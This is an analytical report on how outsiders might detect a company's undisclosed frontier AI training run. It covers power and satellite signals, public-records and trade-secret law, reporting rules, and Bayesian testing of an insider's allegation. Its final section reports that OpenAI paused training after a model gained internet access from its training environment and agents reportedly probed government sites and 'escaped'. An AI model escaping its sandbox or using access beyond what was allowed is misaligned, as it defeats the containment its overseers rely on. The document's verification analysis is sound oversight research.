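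Crawler traffic can be a misleading sign of whether a company is training a model. The share of AI-bot requests from OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, fell from 12.6% in January to 6.8% in November. During that time OpenAI was developing GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled in September. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) reports an earlier fall in the share of AI crawling traffic from the crawler of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, from 14.1% to 2.4%. ByteDance still kept releasing new models.

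A website's own logs could be more useful than these totals. If an insider said that the company had copied a particular medical archive in May, the archive's owner could check whether the company's crawler had visited then and how many pages it had taken. A match would support the insider's account of the data but would be only weak evidence that training had begun.

### The missing fission papers

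Silence has occasionally been good evidence of a secret project. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, searched the city's university library for foreign responses to the discovery. He found none, and noticed that the leading Western fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that their work had become secret because it could lead to a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

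Flyorov was right about the secret work, but the silence was a poor guide to when it began. American physicists organised a voluntary system for withholding fission papers in 1940, mainly to keep useful results from Germany. This was more than a year before the United States committed itself to a full effort to build a bomb in late 1941. Soviet spies had obtained British reports on the bomb in autumn 1941, so Flyorov's letter was not the Soviet government's only evidence and may not have been decisive.

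The inference was strong because physicists normally published quickly, and fission had been one of the most exciting topics in their field. If the chance that all the leading names would disappear from the journals was 90% with a secret programme and 5% without one, the likelihood ratio was 18. Both percentages are invented, but the chance without a programme was surely small.

Leading AI companies are now normally silent about their training methods. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data from its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months before publishing generative AI papers it considered strategic. The lack of a paper on how a company trains its newest model is therefore almost no evidence of a secret run.

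Sudden silence could still be informative, especially from a company that usually publishes. DeepSeek disclosed how many chips it used to train V3 and for how long. If it stopped reporting such details and its best-known researchers stopped publishing at the same time, the change would be worth investigating. The cause might be a secret run, but it might equally be a new publication policy or government pressure.

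Anyone looking for a drop in publishing should choose which researchers to track in advance. If 1,000 researchers each have a 10% chance of publishing nothing for half a year, about 100 will publish nothing for ordinary reasons, and it would be easy to pick a suspicious-looking group from them afterwards.

### Proposals to monitor researchers' employment

Some proposals for international agreements on AI would track the researchers more directly. Scher and Thiergart include "tracking of relevant personnel" in their list of possible mechanisms. They estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing, and suggest confirming that these people are not working on covert national projects. The brief entry does not discuss privacy, though their proposal for interviews calls for neutral locations and guarantees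 of privacy and safety.

Wasil and colleagues, writing a few months earlier, suggested interviewing key staff and protecting whistleblowers, but did not propose monitoring employment. They noted that national intelligence services might detect "personnel movements" around a concealed data center, but warned that using these services could be unnecessarily invasive.

*Article IX* goes furthest, as it would allow an international body to monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas. The body would collect sensitive information but would have to keep as much of it as possible confidential in its reports.

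Monitoring researchers would mostly intrude on the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong. If the body followed 2,000 researchers and 15% of them changed jobs each year, it would have 300 moves to examine, nearly all made for reasons such as pay, family or illness. Tracking researchers' whereabouts would be even more intrusive, because it could reveal medical visits, political meetings or contact with a journalist.

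This monitoring would also do little to test an allegation against an established AI company. It might detect researchers leaving known employers for a covert state project, but if OpenAI were training a secret model with its existing staff, their employment records would correctly show that they worked at OpenAI. If the team is small, publishing a list of likely members, even one compiled from public profiles, might help the company work out who had spoken.

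## Who may lawfully obtain each kind of evidence

Publicly available evidence about a training run is mostly weak. Stronger records, such as a utility's fast power readings or a cloud provider's logs, belong to organisations that usually owe their customers confidentiality. A court or agency can use a subpoena, warrant or similar order to compel a company to hand over records that nobody could get by asking. A journalist, a rival company and a government inspector face different rules even when they look at the same building. US law matters most because most of the leading AI companies and the largest known sites are American, and EU law is a useful comparison.

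### Images taken by the public and journalists

Anyone can buy a satellite image of an American data center. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, restricts the government rather than private people, so the environmental group that commissioned thermal images of xAI's turbines in Memphis didn't need a warrant.

The companies that sell satellite images and the governments that license those companies set the main limits on who can obtain them. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* notes that private satellite companies are not obliged to release their data promptly. During the 2026 war with Iran, Planet Labs, which operates about 200 satellites, announced a 14-day delay on images of some parts of the Middle East. The US government can also order American companies to withhold images of particular places, a power known as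 shutter control. According to Asia Times, this power does not cover MizarVision, a Chinese company that buys satellite images and uses AI to label them. MizarVision published the positions of American aircraft and ships two days before the war began.

These limits probably matter little for an ordinary data center. A government has less reason to hide a commercial site in Ohio than an air base, and a 14-day delay would be only a minor problem for someone checking a 90-day run.

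Drones take sharper pictures but carry more legal risk. Under Federal Aviation Administration rules, anyone flying a small drone for work needs a remote pilot certificate, must normally keep the drone in sight and must generally stay within 400 feet (about 120 metres) of the ground. The EU has much the same height limit. Texas also makes it a crime to fly a drone below 400 feet over certain fenced infrastructure, including power plants and substations. Combined with the federal limit, this leaves almost no legal height at which to fly over such a site. The Texas law could well cover a data center with its own gas plant. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the law against a challenge by press photographers.

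### Public records and their exemptions

Every US state has an open-records law that lets people request documents from state and local government. Epoch AI builds its data center maps partly from such documents, but 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out that state and local laws vary and that some construction information isn't public.

Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before discussing a project. In 2025 Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers. These agreements generally can't override an open-records law, but they can keep the company's name out of early documents, and they give officials a reason to refuse a request until someone challenges the refusal.

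A dispute over public records can outlast a training run. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued The Oregonian newspaper to avoid releasing figures for Google's water use, after a county prosecutor had ruled that they were public. The city settled and released the figures about 13 months later, enough time for four consecutive 90-day training runs. The figures showed that Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water.

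The Freedom of Information Act gives people a similar right to request documents from federal agencies, but it exempts confidential business information. The leading case on that exemption is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked for the annual food-stamp sales of individual shops. The trial court ordered the figures released because it did not expect disclosure to cause "substantial competitive harm", and an appeals court agreed.

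The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that business information is confidential at least when the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. Before this ruling, a journalist could have argued in many courts that releasing last year's electricity total would do a data center company little harm. That argument is now much weaker because the company can respond that it keeps the number private.

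Air-pollution records are easier to obtain. The Clean Air Act does not let companies withhold emission data as a trade secret, and EU law on environmental information has a similar rule. An outsider may therefore be able to learn what a site's generators emit even when its electricity use is confidential.

Detailed information about the grid is harder to get. Federal law protects "critical electric infrastructure information", such as engineering details that could help someone plan an attack, from federal and state open-records requests. It does not protect a facility's general location, so a journalist can usually find out where a data center connects to the grid but may not be able to get the technical details.

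Utilities generally keep individual customers' consumption private. Some follow a "15/15" rule, under which they publish a total only if it covers at least 15 customers and none accounts for more than 15% of it. A very large data center can easily exceed that share in its district, and the utility would then not publish the district's total.

### Ship and aircraft manifests

A ship's manifest records its voyage and cargo, and US customs law makes part of it public. The public part includes the names of the importer and shipper, the general character of the cargo, its weight, and the ports where it was loaded and unloaded. Companies such as Panjiva and ImportGenius collect and analyse this information. They sued the customs agency when it did not provide the same information for aircraft.

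The statute is unclear about whether aircraft manifests have to be public. In July 1996 Congress extended the disclosure rule to them. About three months later it passed a correction that tried to replace a phrase that was no longer in the text, and the official code now contains the words "vessel vessel or aircraft manifest". In *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (2020), the Second Circuit relied on a Senate committee report about the correction and held that only ship manifests have to be public. It considered and disagreed with a 2018 decision by a federal trial court in Minnesota, which had read the statute the other way.

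The distinction matters because AI chips are light, expensive and in demand, which makes air freight attractive. At $3 per chip-hour, an extra 30 days at sea would cost about $216 million in lost use for 100,000 chips. Chips that arrive by truck in servers assembled in Mexico don't appear on a ship's manifest either. Heavy equipment such as transformers and chillers is more likely to come by sea, so public manifests probably reveal more about data center construction than about chips.

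Even when cargo comes by sea, the importer can have its name withheld. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* lets an importer request confidential treatment of its own name and its shippers' names for two years at a time, without having to show that disclosure would cause harm. Accredited journalists may copy the protected names but not publish them. According to International Trade Today, the customs agency said a new online tool would process these requests in as little as 24 hours, down from 60–90 days. Finding no records under an AI company's name is therefore very weak evidence that the company has imported nothing.

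### Competitors

A competitor can buy the same satellite images and request the same public records as anyone else, but trade-secret law limits what it can do with them. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A competitor may work out a trade secret independently or by examining a product it has bought, but it may not obtain one by improper means.

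In *E.I. duPont deNemours Co. v. Christopher* (1970), the Fifth Circuit held that photographing a duPont plant from the air was an improper means of obtaining a trade secret under Texas law, even though the photography was otherwise legal. In March 1969, two photographers took 16 aerial pictures of the Texas plant, which was still under construction, for a client they refused to name. DuPont alleged that the exposed equipment would let a skilled person work out its secret process for making methanol. The photographers argued that they had stayed in public airspace and had not trespassed or broken any confidence. The case was at an early stage, so the ruling established only that duPont had a valid claim to pursue.

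A rival that photographed a half-built data center to copy its cooling design or network layout would face a similar risk. Counting chillers on a finished roof seems much safer, because they remain in plain view and their number may not be a trade secret. The precedent may also apply less strongly to satellite images. The Fifth Circuit wanted to protect companies from spying they could not reasonably have anticipated or prevented, and any large builder today can expect commercial satellites to pass overhead.

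Journalists are in a stronger legal position than competitors. The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), a case about government inspectors, observed that trade-secret law can forbid photography only when the photographer intends to use the secrets revealed. It gave mapmakers and airline passengers as examples of people who may still take pictures. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive goes further, with explicit exceptions for press freedom and for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

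### Suppliers and employees

Utilities and cloud providers already hold detailed records of a developer's activity, but they may not be free to share them.

The best-known US case on detailed electricity data, *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (Seventh Circuit, 2018), concerns homes. Residents of an Illinois city challenged meters that recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The appeals court held that collecting this data was a search, because the readings could reveal when people were at home and which appliances they used. It found the search reasonable because the city's utility collected the data to run the grid rather than to prosecute anyone, and the city had promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. The court warned that shorter intervals or easier police access could change its conclusion.

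A data center has a weaker privacy claim than a home, and the Fourth Amendment does not ordinarily restrict a private utility acting on its own, so contracts and state utility rules are likely to matter more. The court's warning is still relevant to any plan for city-owned utilities to monitor customers for AI training. The detector described earlier needs at least two readings a second, or 1,800 in each 15-minute interval.

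The federal Stored Communications Act generally forbids a cloud provider to volunteer a customer's records to the government unless the customer consents, there is an emergency or another exception applies. It does not forbid giving a private person records that exclude the content of communications, such as how many servers the customer used. The customer's contract usually forbids this, and a provider that broke it could face a lawsuit and lose other customers.

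Employees normally sign confidentiality agreements, and trade-secret law still applies after they leave. A construction contractor or chip distributor may also have agreed to keep a project secret. US law protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That protection doesn't cover giving the same information to a journalist, and it may not help if the secret training run was legal.

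Wasil and colleagues suggest paying people who report violations of an AI agreement. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions that result from their information. An employee who reported an undisclosed run could qualify for an SEC award only if the company had broken securities law in connection with the run, for example by misleading investors about it.

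### Regulators and data center energy

Regulators can usually photograph industrial sites from the air without a warrant. In the Dow case, the Environmental Protection Agency asked to inspect power plants inside a 2,000-acre chemical works a second time, and Dow refused. The agency then hired a commercial photographer, who took pictures from as low as 1,200 feet. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. It considered the open areas of an industrial complex more like an open field than the land around a home.

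The ruling did not settle the law on satellites. The majority said that surveillance with sophisticated equipment "not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology" might require a warrant. Imaging satellites fit that description in 1986, but anyone can now buy commercial images, so a regulator can probably use them too. The caveat could still apply to government spy satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *Satellite Surveillance* notes that these also passed over US territory and could photograph domestic sites.

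The law on thermal images is less clear. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal agents conducted a search when they used a thermal imager to look for marijuana lamps in a home, because the device was not in general public use and revealed information about the inside of the home. The court distinguished the Dow case, saying that an industrial complex doesn't have the same protection as a home. A regulator could therefore probably measure the heat from a data center's outdoor chillers without a warrant. A company might reply that the heat reveals activity inside its buildings, where the Dow ruling recognised a reasonable expectation of privacy, and neither case decides that question.

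Regulators may soon receive much more routine information about data centers' energy use. In March, the US government's energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026), announced three voluntary pilot studies covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Washington, DC. EIA said in a letter that the studies would also include questions about electricity generated on site, which utility records can miss. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) reported in April that the agency planned to follow the pilots with a mandatory survey.

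EIA formally proposed an annual survey on November 27, 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover data centers of 1 MW or more and have about 1,400 respondents. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, so no company has to answer the survey yet. The 1 MW threshold is a tenth of the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable, so the survey could reveal sites that analysts have missed, but annual figures would be much less useful for identifying a 90-day run. Whether a journalist could obtain one site's answers would depend partly on the confidentiality EIA promised respondents.

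Other federal measures concern utilities. Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1, 2026. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the bill would require EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an annual survey of the electricity industry. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has also approved a proposal for utilities to report to a registry of large loads any customer using 50 MW or more. A site running the 130 MW example would far exceed that threshold.

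Since 2024, data centers in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power have had to report their energy use, water use and other measures every year. The European Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU as a whole but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Operators must also publish some information unless it is a business secret.

### Reporting of large training runs

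Energy surveys do not collect information about which model a company is training. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a more direct requirement, that companies report quarterly on training runs above 10^26 operations, including any planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the rule became final.

In January 2024 the department had also proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The rule appears never to have become final, and it would have revealed little about an American company's secret run because it covered only foreign customers.

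California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the larger companies must also publish a safety framework. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents. It also receives summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments the larger companies make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public can't obtain these submissions through an open-records request.

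SB 53 does not require a company to tell anyone when it starts training. A secret model might first appear in a confidential summary after the company begins using it internally. The law protects certain employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. Its main requirements are due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers and publish annual reports. The act also contains no general requirement to announce a training run.

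The EU's AI Act does have a notification duty tied to training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will be reached. The example run would get there in about three days:

10^25 FLOP / (4 × 10^19 FLOP/s) = 250,000 s ≈ 2.9 days

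The notice would therefore be due within about 17 days of the start, or possibly earlier, because a company planning such a run would know its approximate size in advance. The Commission would learn of the run long before it finished. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it must protect trade secrets when doing so.

A company could argue that it owed no notice of a secret internal model that it never intended to sell in the EU, and it is hard to predict whether that argument would succeed. The Act's definition of a provider depends on placing a model on the EU market, and the Act generally excludes research and development before that point. But a passage in its preamble about purely internal use states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

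| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What the regulator receives | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA data center survey | Proposed | Nothing yet; annual site data if adopted | Nothing yet |
| EU data center reporting | In force | Annual energy, water and capacity data for each site | National and EU totals; some information from operators |
| US training-run reporting | Proposal lapsed | Nothing | Nothing |
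| US cloud-customer reporting | Apparently never final | Nothing | Nothing |
| California SB 53 | In force | Safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Safety frameworks; reports on released models |
| New York RAISE Act | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 | Nothing yet; safety incidents from 2027 | Safety plans and annual state reports from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | In force | Notice of models above 10^25 FLOP | A list of models, without trade secrets |

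An American company could thus keep a training run from the public and from every US regulator without necessarily breaking a reporting law.

### Foreign governments

A foreign government can lawfully learn much without the cooperation of the country where a data center stands. Wasil and colleagues distinguish methods a government can use alone, such as satellite images, customs data and financial intelligence, from inspections that need the host country's permission. Under international law, a country generally does not need another's consent to photograph it from space. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what countries report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

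Governments along the chip supply chain can also use their own trade records. Taiwan's customs service, for example, can examine records of exports to the United States, including the air shipments that US law keeps out of public manifests. These records may not name the chips' final user.

Power readings are much harder for a foreign government to obtain lawfully. Wasil and colleagues mention that a government might get grid data through espionage, but that would normally be a crime in the country being spied on. Inspectors would need permission to install their own meter at a site. The notice that the European Commission may receive under the AI Act is unusual because it gives a foreign authority direct information about an American company's training run.

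### Access to each kind of evidence

| Signal | Who holds it | Who may lawfully obtain it | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Satellite companies, governments | Anyone who pays for commercial images | Delays and government restrictions |
| Drone and thermal images | Whoever takes them | Private parties; probably regulators | Flight rules; unsettled law on heat from buildings |
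| Building and air permits | State and local agencies | Anyone, on request | Exemptions, confidentiality agreements and delay |
| Electricity and water totals | Utilities, some regulators | The customer; sometimes the public | Customer confidentiality |
| Second-by-second power readings | Utilities, grid operators | The utility; grid regulators in some cases | Contracts and grid-security rules |
| Sea cargo | US customs | Anyone | Importers can have their names withheld |
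| Air cargo | Customs agencies, carriers | Customs agencies and the companies involved | No duty to make manifests public |
| Chip orders | Suppliers and buyers | The parties; investors see broad totals | Contracts and trade-secret law |
| Cloud usage records | Cloud providers | The provider and its customer | Contracts; limits on volunteering records to the government |
| Company accounts | Companies, securities regulators | Anyone, once published | Totals that combine many activities |
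| Job advertisements | Employers, recruitment sites | Anyone | Missing project names |
| Crawler logs | Website owners, network companies | The website owner; the public sees summaries | Owners need not share them |
| Notice of a large model | European Commission | The Commission; the public sees a list | Trade secrets; doubt about internal models |
| Internal training records | The developer | Authorised staff; officials, through protected reports | Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law |

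## Testing an insider's allegation against several signals

An investigator who has lawfully obtained several of these records still has to judge how strong they are as combined evidence. In an invented example, an employee tells a journalist in early April that their employer secretly began training a very large model in Building 3 of one of its campuses in the week of March 2. The employee says it is a pretraining run on 100,000 H100s that will last 90 days. "Secretly" here means only that the company has not announced the run publicly.

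The company already trains models, serves customers and is growing quickly. If the allegation is false, the company probably opened Building 3 for ordinary work.

### What each signal should show

| Signal | If the allegation is true | If the company is merely growing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Building 3 finished by early March, fans turning | The same |
| Chip deliveries | Enough chips delivered weeks or months before March | The same, perhaps in smaller numbers |
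| Monthly electricity total | A rise in March that lasts about three months | A rise in March or another month |
| Second-by-second power | A training cadence from the week of March 2 | No lasting cadence, or one that starts in another week |
| Cloud provider's records | 100,000 chips exchanging data mainly with one another | Many separate jobs, or constant traffic with outside users |
| Job advertisements | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |
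| Internal or contractor's schedule | A large job starting in the week of March 2 | Usually no large job starting that week |

The signals that are easiest to obtain are also the ones that differ least between the two columns.

### From 20% to 58%

The investigator starts with a 20% probability that the allegation is true, which might be reasonable for a confirmed employee whose story nobody has checked. That figure and all the probabilities below are assumptions. Each likelihood ratio is the second column divided by the third.

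| Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 3 has enough capacity | 99% | 94% | 1.05 |
| Power use rose | 72% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Enough chips arrived | 88% | 80% | 1.1 |
| A record confirms the start date | 80% | 20% | 4 |

The investigator begins with the capacity, power and delivery evidence:

starting odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

combined ratio: 1.05 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.386

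new odds: 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.347

probability: 0.347 / 1.347 ≈ 26%

All three signals match the employee's account, yet together they add only six percentage points. The investigator then obtains the calendar of a contractor who maintains the campus network. In a February entry that was never public, the contractor noted that no work was allowed in Building 3 from March 3 onward because a large job was starting.

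new odds: 0.347 × 4 = 1.386

probability: 1.386 / 2.386 ≈ 58%

Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

| Assumption changed | After the three weak signals | After the date match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 58% |
| Starting probability of 5% | 7% | 23% |
| Starting probability of 50% | 58% | 85% |
| Weak signals worth nothing | 20% | 50% |
| Weak signals worth 1.2, 1.5 and 1.3 | 37% | 70% |
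| Date match worth 2 | 26% | 41% |
| Date match worth 10 | 26% | 78% |

The result depends most on how credible the employee was to begin with, which satellite images cannot show. Even if the original assumptions are correct, a newspaper that reported a run as fact whenever its probability was 58% would be wrong about four times in ten.

### Why a specific date helps

The 20% in the date row comes from assuming that the company starts a large job in Building 3 about once every five weeks anyway. The ratio would be 8 if it started one every ten weeks, and only 1.6 if it started one every two weeks. An investigator needs the contractor's calendar for the whole year, because one week's entry doesn't show how often large jobs start.

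The same calendar would support a vaguer allegation much less. If the employee had said only that the run began "in spring", any large job that started in a 13-week period would have matched. With a 20% chance of a large job starting each week, the chance of at least one start in that period is about 95%, so the likelihood ratio could be no higher than about 1.06.

Checking a specific date can also weaken the employee's allegation. If the calendar covered the week of March 2 and listed no large job, the ratio would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the probability would fall from 26% to about 8%.

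Predictions are better still, because nobody can fit them to records that don't exist yet. The employee might say in April that the run will stop for repairs in the week of April 20 and finish in the week of June 1. The journalist should write down both dates, and what would count as a match, before looking for records. If the same 80% and 20% applied to each date, three independent matches would have a combined ratio of 64 and raise the probability to about 96%. Two matches and a miss would have a ratio of only 4 × 4 × 0.25 = 4, the same as a single match.

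Those three dates might not be independent, however. The employee could have copied them all from one schedule for a different job.

### Counting one fact twice

If a building permit lists 14 chillers and a satellite image shows 14 chillers, the investigator has two documents but only one fact about the building. The image makes it more certain that the chillers exist, but anyone who had read the permit would expect to see them there whether or not the allegation was true. The correct calculation is:

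combined ratio = ratio of the permit × ratio of the image, given the permit

The last term is close to 1. Ignoring this causes little error with one extra document and a ratio of 1.05, but the error grows quickly. If ten documents all reported the same rise in power use, and the investigator multiplied the odds by 1.2 for each, the probability would go from 20% to 61%. Counting the rise once would bring the probability to 23%.

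The worked example contains a milder form of this mistake. New chips use electricity whatever they are doing, so an investigator who knows about the deliveries should already expect power use to rise. If the chance of a rise is 85% when the allegation is true and 80% when it is false, the rise has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 instead of 1.2. The probability that the allegation is true is then 23% after the weak signals and 55% after the date match.

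Two people's accounts can also depend on the same source. If two employees heard about the run at the same meeting and both misunderstood what they heard, their agreement is little better evidence than one account.

### Mistaking any training for the alleged run

The power-based detector described earlier caught at least 96% of simulated training runs, with 1% false alarms. The allegation is about a particular run, though, and this company trains models constantly. Suppose it would have some other large training job in Building 3 80% of the time:

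probability of an alarm if the allegation is false: 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.77

likelihood ratio: 0.96 / 0.77 ≈ 1.25

An almost perfect training detector then provides about as much evidence about the allegation as the ordinary rise in power use. It would provide far more at a building where the company had no other reason to train anything.

The contractor's calendar has a similar weakness. An honest employee might know that a large job started on March 3 but wrongly believe it was training a secret model, when it was reinforcement learning on a product already on sale. If a quarter of false allegations arise this way, the calendar would match 80% of those and 20% of the rest, or 35% overall. The ratio then drops from 4 to about 2.3, and the final probability from 58% to 44%.

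To tell the two jobs apart, the investigator needs details that differ between them. A record showing that one job used 100,000 chips would help, since a smaller job could not explain it. An internal document naming the model would help more.

### Treating a missing signal as a refutation

A failed search matters only to the extent that it should have succeeded:

ratio of finding nothing = (1 − chance of detection if true) / (1 − chance of detection if false)

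The following cases start from a probability of 20% and assume a 1% false-alarm rate. To favour the test, they also assume that the company trains nothing else in Building 3.

| Chance of detecting the run | Ratio of finding nothing | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 96%: suitable meter, conditions like the simulation | 0.04 | 1% |
| 50%: suitable meter, but batteries may smooth the load | 0.51 | 11% |
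| 5%: a distant voltage sensor | 0.96 | 19% |

The company would have almost no defence if it answered the allegation by pointing out that no nearby sensor had detected anything. An image from March 5 showing Building 3 without a roof, however, would nearly refute the employee's account, because a finished roof would certainly have been visible. The investigator should estimate the chance of detection before searching, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that an empty result was decisive or that it never mattered.

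### Details that were already public

A matching date is strong evidence only if the person making the allegation could not have looked it up. Epoch AI's public timeline for Huawei's Horinger campus, for example, gives building numbers, dates and megawatts. Someone who had never been there could use it to make up a detailed allegation, and the investigator would then "confirm" each detail with the same images the timeline was based on.

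If the March start date had been public, the calendar would match a fabricated allegation as easily as a true one. Its ratio would be 1, and the probability would stay at 26%. If the investigator thought there was an even chance that the employee could have found the date somewhere, the calendar would match a false allegation about half the time:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

likelihood ratio: 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6

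That gives a final probability of about 36%, so it is worth searching old web pages, permits, job adverts and social media for each detail before contacting anyone for records.

Mistakes in public sources can help show whether a supposed insider is repeating published information. Epoch AI originally estimated that Abilene had 600 MW running by April 1, 2026, but the real figure seems to have been about 200 MW. A supposed Abilene engineer who gave the 600 MW figure in April would probably have been repeating that estimate. That wouldn't prove the whole account false, since real employees also use public estimates to fill gaps in their knowledge. But someone who said 200 MW before Oracle's post implied the same figure would have deserved much more trust.

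### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes largely independent checks. This working paper, mostly by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, describes six "layers" that states could use to check one another's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. If fully developed, each layer could verify compliance by itself, and the others would cover its failures. The last column of the table is an inference from how each layer works.

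| Layer | How it would work | Must the company cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | Yes |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Yes, to install them |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and repeated calculations test whether declared jobs account for all the computing | Yes, to install meters and declare jobs |
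| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | No, but staff need legal protection |
| Interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies between accounts | Usually, unless an authority can compel staff to attend |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources and intercepted communications, among other methods | No |

Of the six layers, Baker and colleagues describe only national intelligence as possibly feasible for one state acting alone. They treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to these layers. Apart from the employee's own account, most of what a journalist could collect about Building 3 therefore falls outside the six layers.

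Cooperation makes the largest difference to the accounting. An outsider who subtracts known uses from a company's total capacity has to guess at both. With analog sensors, the company declares its jobs, inspectors repeat some of the calculations to check the declarations, and meters show whether anything is left over. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar approach, in which a data center shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The alleged run needs:

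100,000 chips × 2,160 hours = 216 million chip-hours

If the campus had 400,000 H100s, it would have 864 million chip-hours over the 90 days. If inspectors verified jobs using 800 million of them, only 64 million would remain, too few for the alleged run to have taken place there. Inspectors would also have to check that none of the declared jobs was the alleged run.

The hardware layers still need a lot of development. Baker and colleagues think the personnel layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work. Their view seems more plausible for a company's secret run, since employees can leave and a company has less power over them than a state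 has, but neither paper tests this.

The benefit of using several layers depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If three layers would each miss a run 30% of the time and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if all three relied on the same list of declared buildings, and the run took place in a building missing from that list, three layers would be no better than one.

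### OpenAI's September 2026 pause

Testing any of these methods requires a period when outsiders know what a company's chips were doing, and OpenAI may have provided one by accident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 document on how the company handles its models from training to release, discusses a model that gained limited internet access from its training environment. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it investigated. If outside signals can detect frontier training, some of them should have changed on those dates.

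No outside record of the pause appears to be public. Press reports can't replace one because they relied on OpenAI's own statements, so they count as a single source. They also leave some doubt about when the pause began. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, says OpenAI decided to halt development hours after a disclosure on Friday, September 25. But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that inference for the most capable models "remains stopped", which suggests an earlier start. The company may have stopped different jobs on different days. A power record from the right site might show which account is correct.

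Total electricity use may have changed very little. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that the pause affected only internal development, while ChatGPT and the public API (the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models) kept running. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Nine days before the pause began, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity. It therefore had good reason to use idle training chips to serve customers, if it could move that work onto them.

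Even if the chips had stayed idle, a monthly bill might not have revealed it. Take a campus that normally draws 700 MW, 130 MW of it for paused training. If those chips fell to a quarter of their full power, demand would drop by about 98 MW. The pause covered 11 of September's 30 days:

98 MW × 11 / 30 ≈ 36 MW

That is about 5% of the campus's average, small enough for cooler weather or a quiet week to explain. A proper test would need better records:

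- OpenAI's job logs, listing which sites trained the paused models and when each job stopped and restarted.
- At least two power readings a second from those sites, for several weeks before, during and after the pause.
- The output of on-site generators and batteries.
- Traffic between servers and with outside users, to show whether chips moved from training to customers.
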